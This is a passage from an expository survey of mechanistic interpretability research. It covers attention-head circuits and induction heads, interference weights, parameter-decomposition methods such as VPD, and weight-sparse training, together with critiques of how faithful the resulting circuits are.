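*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) checked how much such estimates matter. It scored neurons in Pythia-1b on 400 prompts using RelP, which modifies the slopes, and then tested the selected candidates causally. The final circuit had 18 neurons. The scores ignored effects that pass through later MLPs, which could undervalue some neurons, but including those effects can credit two neurons in a chain with the same contribution. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 either way. They also ranked in the top 35 when the slopes were averaged over several points, as in EAP-IG, and 44 of the top 50 neurons in that ranking were also in the original top 50. For this grammatical task, at least, the choice of scoring method made little difference to which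 neurons ranked highest.

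## Reading the computation from the weights

The weights behind an attribution graph are the same for every prompt, so if researchers could read a mechanism directly from the weights, their description would also cover the rare inputs on which a model might misbehave.

### The two circuits of an attention head

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues tried to read the computation from the weights of small transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, every route through the network starts at an input token and ends at the score for an output token. Multiplying the weight matrices along a route therefore gives a table whose rows and columns each correspond to a known token.

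Each attention head has two such tables. W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, W_U turns the residual stream into logits, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's query, key, value and output matrices:

QK circuit = W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_E

OV circuit = W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

The QK circuit contains the attention score between each possible current token and each possible earlier token, so it determines where the head attends. The OV circuit contains the effect of attending to a token on the score of each possible next token, so it determines what the head copies or promotes. For example, one head attends from "K" to an earlier "Israel" and promotes "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. A third matrix, W_U·W_E, describes the path that skips attention, so it can only capture which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

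We can also predict mistakes from the tables. Suppose a head puts half its attention on an earlier "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and its OV circuit would add 4 to the scores of "mind" and "bay" at full attention. The head then adds 2 to both scores after either token, which raises the correct "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" but also the incorrect "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It can't raise only the correct phrases because its OV circuit doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in real heads.

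Even with every label, each table has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is completely clear but too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once.

### How an induction head works

With two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains four induction heads.

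The mechanism needs two heads:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "B" now also carries the information "preceded by A".
2. At the second "A", the induction head forms a query for "A". Its keys read what the first head wrote, so the best match is the position preceded by "A", which is the position of "B".
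3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "B".

Suppose the text is "A B C A" and a match adds 5 to the attention score.

| Position | Token | Written by the first head | Score from the last "A" | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | 0.007 |

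If the OV circuit adds 4 to a token's score at full attention, "B" gains about 3.9. A single layer can't do this, because the key at position 2 would contain nothing about the token before "B".

In terms of weights, the attention score depends on a longer product that runs through both heads:

score(t, s) = x_tᵀ · W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_OV,prev · W_E · x_(s−1)

Here x_t is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position t and zeros elsewhere, W_QK is W_Qᵀ·W_K in the induction head, and W_OV,prev is W_O·W_V in the first head. If the explanation is right, this product should give high scores to identical tokens, and the induction head's OV circuit should raise the output score of the token the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues checked both using eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises its own score. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had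 strongly positive eigenvalues for both the product and the OV circuit, though this shows copying only on average, so there may be exceptions.

They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such text, but the heads still attended to the right places. Studying weights is attractive because researchers can predict this kind of generalisation for any token from the product of matrices, without a dataset of examples.

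### Why known features are not enough

Most transformers also have MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding them. Transcoders seem to avoid this difficulty, because a researcher could multiply out the weights between features, tokens and logits to get labelled tables for the whole model.

This is difficult because all these features interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features. In the pentagon from the superposition toy model, the virtual weights between different features are the inner products of their directions, 0.31 or −0.81. The network only has to reproduce each feature, so ideally these weights would all be 0. They make up 20 of the network's 25 virtual weights and are by-products of the compression, even though every feature is known exactly.

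Researchers call these interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses two ways to define them. One is to compare each virtual weight with its ideal value in a larger network that didn't need to compress its features. The other is to remove the weight and measure the change in the model's loss. Under this definition, a weight counts as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

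Two copies of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions started training from different random weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In another toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Discarding the small weights would therefore remove useful weights and keep some interference weights. The weights connecting the base64 feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* to the logits showed the same overlap.

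More elaborate ways of ranking weights do better, at least in toy models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking and tests it by keeping only the top-ranked virtual weights. On a toy model of this kind with 128 features, it separated the interference weights from the rest so well that the pruned model had a lower loss than the original.

### A small transformer written out in full

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a language model they had trained on English text and code. The model is a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation step, so the products of its matrices are the same on every input. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added back the transcoder's error to keep the output exact, and multiplied out every connection.

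The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are 4,096 logits. These sizes give six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 21 million |
| Inputs to logits, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 21 million |
| Inputs to features, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Features to logits | 17 million |
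| Attention scores between pairs of inputs, in the four heads | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count. These weights can't all vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million virtual weights that connect tokens directly to logits are computed from two matrices with only 2.1 million entries in total.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Of the three routes to the output, the direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention route to "ely" and the MLP route to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token to which all three routes give a fairly high score.

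The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. A wrong label can't explain this, because the weight connects two ordinary tokens. Even with all the right features, a researcher who read off the largest weights would have found a meaningless connection.

### Effective weights and helpful weights

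Turner and colleagues use two measures to tell such weights apart. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness(w) = ½ · E[Var_p(a)] = ½ · E[aᵀ·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·a]

Here a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, p is the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula reduces to

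effectiveness(w) = ½ · w² · E[s² · p_j·(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045, and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08. The smaller weight is about 1,800 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token that other routes have already made extremely unlikely.

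Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight to a single logit, it has an exact form:

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w·(1 if j is the correct next token, otherwise 0)]

With the earlier weight of 1 and a probability of 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when token j comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when another token does. So the weight is helpful if token j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. The formula also proves that the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful. The second term is always zero because "utions" never comes next, and the first is negative for any positive weight.

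This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The weight to "T" is the most effective and the weight to "E" is second, and the other top weights also lead to plausible endings in capitals. Large weights can be helpful, though. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to tokens that make up Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these weights were ineffective and harmful.

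One feature activates on line breaks in blocks of code. Attention to nearby code provides the signal that activates it, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on them. This inhibition appears among the most effective weights but not among the largest positive ones, which come from token positions. An opposing contribution through attention almost exactly cancels the effect of position, so an explanation based on the largest positive weights could wrongly conclude that the feature depends on how far into the text a line break occurs.

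### How many weights are left

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole model over a billion tokens and found that the most effective weights were almost all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss.

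They then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective. The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats (the natural-logarithm unit), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, made predictions much worse.

Removing 85% of the virtual weights leaves about 50 million, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. A better ranking of the weights would probably not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the sample's total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million for the whole model, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates assume that the effects of single weights add up when many are removed together, which may not be true.

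Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense in this basis, meaning it has too many important connections when described in terms of these tokens and features. They think a different set of units might give a sparser description. For example, grouping tokens by language or part of speech could replace many separate weights with one. They also note that some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic and that the attention heads probably are too.

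Filtering weights by their effects on training text also loses part of the advantage of studying weights, because a weight that never matters on that text counts as interference even though it could still matter on an unusual input. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They suspect these weights matter less for alignment, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

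### Splitting the weights instead

Another approach is to divide the weights into mechanisms without first finding features in the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across several neurons in different layers. One of the simpler vectors could contain exactly the contributions to the weights that store this fact. Removing that vector should change the network's answer to a question about the sky's color and leave unrelated answers alone.

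Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate which parameter vectors matter for an input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including the superposition model and one with computations spread over several layers. But each vector has as many entries as the whole network has parameters, so applying APD to a language model would take an extreme amount of compute.

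*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, made the approach more scalable by splitting each weight matrix into smaller pieces. It also replaced the slope estimates with a learned prediction of each piece's importance, tested by removing random amounts of the unimportant pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They set four requirements:

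- The pieces must add up to the original weights.
- The network should need as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination and by any amount, should leave the output unchanged.
- Each piece should be simple.

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors u and v:

W = Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ + Δ

For an input x, a piece computes the number v·x and adds (v·x)u to the output, so v is its reading direction and u its writing direction. In the exclusive-or network from the beginning, the weights into the hidden layer are one such piece, which computes x1 + x2 and sends the result to both hidden neurons. The matrix Δ contains whatever the pieces leave out. A separate term in training keeps Δ small, and the third requirement also applies to it.

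### Removing pieces in any combination

A second network predicts the causal importance, g, of every piece at every token position, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Training pushes these values down, so that few pieces count as needed. Each piece is then multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, whereas a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Whatever the values of r, the output probabilities should stay close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence.

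This is stricter than removing everything unimportant at once. Suppose piece A adds 3 to a logit and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unimportant, but removing only one changes the logit by 3. VPD therefore has to count both as important.

The requirement also rules out a kind of false explanation. Suppose a layer passes on a number unchanged, and a decomposition describes this with two identical pieces, one counted as important on English text and the other on French. On English text, the English piece alone gives the right output, but if the French piece stays at half strength, the output is 1.5 times the correct value, and at full strength it is twice the correct value. Likewise, a decomposition can't store a separate piece for every training example, because the pieces for other examples would interfere.

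Nobody can test every combination, so the training samples r in two ways. One chooses values at random, and the other uses gradient ascent to search for the values that damage the output most. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this adversarial search in training, removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces made the output worse than random.

Rank-one pieces can still mix mechanisms. Some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when v·x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. VPD therefore also penalises pieces that are important often:

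penalty for piece c ∝ n_c · log₂(1 + n_c)

where n_c is roughly the number of positions at which the piece is important. One piece used 8 times has a penalty of 25.4. Two pieces used 4 times each have a total of 18.6, so training favours splitting the piece when the parts do separate work.

### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were important at each token position.

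| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of original training compute that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces together account for nearly all of the model's performance, but the small selections do less well than their losses suggest. Keeping random amounts of the unimportant pieces gives better predictions than removing them all, so those pieces seem to contribute something. (Training never directly optimised the important pieces on their own, which could also explain some of the difference.)

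Increasing the number of available pieces eightfold, from half to four times the standard number, barely changed how many the model used, but the number of features in transcoders grew with dictionary size. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the splitting that makes a dictionary's features depend on the size the researcher chooses.

VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. But VPD trains directly on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on each layer separately. When the researchers trained both on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it still did better on tests that differed from its training. In a test where a language model had to spot the one example that didn't belong, VPD's pieces and ordinary transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret, once the researchers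 ignored importance values below 0.1.

### One attention behaviour, several heads

Elhage and colleagues treated attention heads as units, but VPD's pieces can extend across all the heads in a layer. Each pair of a query piece c and a key piece c′ contributes its own term to a head's QK circuit:

W_QK = Σ_c Σ_c′ v_c · (u_c·u_c′) · v_c′ᵀ

where each u includes only the entries that belong to that head. (The formula leaves out the model's encoding of position, which changes the strength of each term with the distance between tokens.) In the second of the model's four layers, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 pairs.

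One query piece and one key piece, both important at more than 96% of positions, interacted in several heads, most strongly at short distances. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Several heads in this layer therefore attend to the previous token, which is the first step of an induction head, although one does so more than the others.

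The same query piece, with a different key piece, directed attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. A third pair attended from forms of "to be" to an earlier "it", as in "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues call this pair overzealous because it often matches a verb with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A researcher who gave each head a single label would have missed most of these distinctions.

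### When six pieces seem to be enough

VPD's strict test also exposes a weakness in ordinary ways of finding circuits. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her". When they tested the set only by removing everything else, six pieces were enough and raised the probability to 0.895. In one pathway, attention carried forward the information that "princess" is female. The other pathway made pronouns more likely after the verb "lost".

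But when an adversarial search chose which of the remaining pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 pieces, trained to withstand such removals, kept it at 0.443. The six pieces can produce the answer, but the model also has pathways that would produce different answers, and other pieces normally suppress them. Many automated methods test a circuit only by removing everything else at once, so their circuits may also be too small. The 150-piece explanation is more complete, but the researchers didn't try to interpret all of it.

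"The prince lost his crown" gave a similar graph, which shared 95 pieces with the first. The six-piece version for "prince" seemed less specific to gender, and it predicted "his" on the "princess" sentence. This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece has one reading direction and one writing direction, a researcher should be able to change what it does without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on a piece in the third layer that was important on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. A simple rule that responds to colons couldn't have done this, because colons have many other uses.

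Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small change to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the edit did on the text around emoticons, but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces dedicated to them. The experiment shows that a researcher can use a piece's description to change behaviour predictably, at least in a favourable case, but it doesn't show that VPD is a better way to edit a model than LoRA.

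### Open objections

Robustness is the most serious problem, because the third requirement is VPD's main claim to describe the network's own mechanisms. The longer the adversarial search, the more damage it does:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search has therefore made the model confidently wrong by removing only pieces that supposedly don't matter.

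Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. Suppose 1,000 unused pieces each add noise of 0.01 to a logit, half of it positive and half negative. The noise cancels out, but removing only the negative contributions leaves a total of 5, even though none of these pieces is part of the computation. To limit this effect, the search has to use the same removals for every text in a batch. The results in the table come from a batch of 128, so noise specific to one text is unlikely to explain the breakdown. The researchers expect that much better robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is enough.

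Whether VPD works on large models is another open question. It has decomposed a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the published case studies cover only a few of that model's behaviours. The pieces also have to be grouped, since one mechanism may involve several matrices. The current grouping method compares only pieces that are important at the same token position, so it could fail to group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which act at different positions.

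Olah, Turner and Conerly question whether mechanisms add up in the weights. Suppose a network has to double two features and stores them as opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4, which is wrong. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but that is less natural when two features share only part of their weights.

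Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't fully explain the model's computation. VPD's graphs use gradients to estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but such a graph isn't enough to calculate the model's output. That would require describing how the pieces interact at each nonlinearity, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also treats separating intended connections from interference as an open question for methods that split the weights. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference in the virtual weights between pieces, because the pieces also pass information through the crowded residual stream.

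## Training networks whose structure is easier to read

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's intended connections separate from interference. Some researchers therefore change the training so that the network has fewer connections or related ones are grouped together.

### Looking for modules

A machine is easier to understand if each of its parts works mostly on its own. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether neural networks divide up in this way. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the edges. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into groups, looking for a low normalised cut:

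n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i, and vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. Suppose two groups each have internal edges with a total strength of 9, and the edges between them have a total strength of 2. Each volume is 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20, or 0.2. If the same total strength were divided so that each group had 5 inside and 10 ran between them, the n-cut would be 1.

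Any uneven set of weights forms some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Trained networks usually had clearer clusters than untrained ones, and six large image classifiers also had clearer clusters than nearly all their shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, only one of ten networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs had clearer clusters than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five had weaker clusters than all of theirs. Adding a penalty for weak clustering during training made small networks more modular with little loss of accuracy.

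But strongly connected neurons don't necessarily do a single job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules by function instead. They trained networks to take four numbers and return a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They then froze the weights and learned a mask that removed every weight not needed for a + b. With the remaining weights, a recurrent network always got a + b right but got c + d right only 1% of the time, which is chance. With only the removed weights, it got a + b right 2% of the time and c + d right 100% of the time. The network had learned addition twice, so a researcher who understood one adder would still have to find and study the other.

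A network's architecture can also encourage related features to group together. The designers of AlexNet split its first two layers into two separate branches so that they could train it on two chips. One branch developed black-and-white edge detectors and the other colour detectors, and the same division appears whenever researchers retrain the network. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found a more extreme case in InceptionV1, where all 30 curve-related features of one layer are in a branch with 96 of its 480 neurons. The probability of this by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰, although the branch's larger filters may partly explain the grouping. The weights of networks without branches also separate colour from black and white, so branches may only expose a grouping that forms anyway. Knowing which branch contains the curve detectors helps a researcher find them but doesn't explain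 how they work.

### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained individual connections instead. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and held most of the weights at zero, leaving as few as 1 in 1,000. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update every weight as usual, including those at zero.
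2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

A removed connection can therefore return if its update is large enough to displace another. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually reaching the target halfway through. The researchers also limited activations, though less strictly, to about 1 in 4. They gave the model a separate, dense table of which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights didn't have to store this information.

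To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible completions each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node in these circuits is very small: one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point at which a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. Every node i gets a learned number τ_i, which determines whether it stays in the circuit:

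activation of node i = x_i if τ_i > 0, otherwise its average over the training data

pruning loss = task loss + c·(number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets how strongly the method favours small circuits. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct completion. Circuits in the sparse models were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

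### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign, which distinguishes double marks from single ones. A researcher can read both the features and the connections in this circuit, including why the head attends to the opening mark.

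Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list of the same length has two and an average of 0.2. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens without any more open brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the circuit to wrongly close it with one bracket.

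The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model, as the circuit also predicts. These results are stronger evidence than a pruning score because they show how the whole model behaves on new kinds of input.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so they think someone could have found it without a task in mind. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

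### What readable structure costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

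Removing more weights from a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The researchers struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed unstable training and scalability as the method's main limitations. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tries to reduce the efficiency gap by constraining activations instead of weights.

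### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third, and the circuits looked readable. But four further tests suggested that the circuits did not match what the models were doing.

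- Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.
- In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names.
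- Some nodes changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.
- Circuits often failed on new prompts that the full model could handle.

The last test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", always with one male and one female name. A circuit can predict the right pronoun in these sentences by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

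One cause may be the model's rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 10, with 1 unit in the direction of the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that unit to 0.1. If a circuit's final vector has length 1, with 0.5 units in that direction, rescaling leaves the 0.5 unchanged. Pruning can therefore remove most of the nodes that support an answer and still strengthen that answer. Fixing the divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger. This change improved performance on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worsened performance in a smaller one.

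Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The critique also applies less directly to the published circuits, because Drori set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that using averages is not a perfect test either. A commenter on Drori's essay recommended removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, as parameter decomposition does.

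### Effects on neurons and single weights

Limiting connections also affects features, since a neuron with few inputs is less able to mix unrelated things. Some nodes in the string circuit had the same meaning on all the training data, not only on the task. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations directly. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on a token. Given descriptions of the neurons, a language model identified which texts activated them with an accuracy of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The accuracy was 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.67 for a dense model with the same number of neurons, so the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.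 In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the right word at least 95% of its original probability. Cammarata's retrained vision network, however, had legible neurons without a limit on activations.

Because the useful units of this model are known, it can also be used to test other methods. The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. Even with this help, neither method recovered the neurons exactly. The average cosine similarity between each real neuron and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder's output directions and 0.47 for the autoencoder's. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This shows that compression can produce superposition, although a dense model trained from scratch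 might learn different features that need less mixing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short program that picks out those places. To test the program, they kept the weight active only where the program applied:

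recovery = 1 − (L_program − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

where each L is the model's loss. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and keeping it only in the selected places leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.75. They accepted a program if it reached this level on new text, applied to no more than half of all positions, and left little for the weight to do elsewhere.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
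|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

One neuron in the first model detects numbers, and separate weights into it respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes, and most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no description. The programs could only check nearby tokens, so they would have missed weights that depend on meaning.

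### Making an existing model sparser

Two other methods start from a trained model. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders*, left the model unchanged and trained dictionaries to describe it, with a learned mask on the virtual weights between their features:

f_later = σ(Σ (M ⊙ V)·f_earlier)

V contains the virtual weights, each entry of the mask M is 0 or 1, and σ is the activation function. The mask is the same for every input, so it can remove interference weights permanently. On Pythia-70m, reconstruction improved as the mask allowed more connections, but it remained poor, partly because many features never activated. The attention patterns still came from the original model. Feature splitting also added connections, since a feature that depends on "animal" may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat". Readable connections can also show the wrong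 mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* described a toy model whose multi-step circuits were represented by the transcoder as sums of one-step circuits.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself through further training. They added a gate, either open or closed, to every attention connection and minimised the number of open gates while keeping the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with an original loss of 3.48. The much larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target of 2.29 compared with 2.25.

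Before this training, it took 61 attention heads to explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a sequence of letters. Afterwards, it took 9. Across several tasks, circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections. Attribution graphs also became simpler. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. The training did not constrain the MLPs in this way, so it is easier to see where information moves than how the model transforms it.

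### Why a readable model doesn't explain a dense one

The 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 don't explain how the original used 61. Two networks can give identical outputs by different routes, as a second way of computing exclusive-or shows:

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

This network's hidden neurons detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second is on". The hidden neurons in the earlier exclusive-or network detect neither, so an explanation of how one network works would be false of the other.

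Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense language models tend to have difficulty with the same tokens, and the long-list failure occurs in both. These similarities make a shared mechanism more plausible, but different mechanisms could also produce them.

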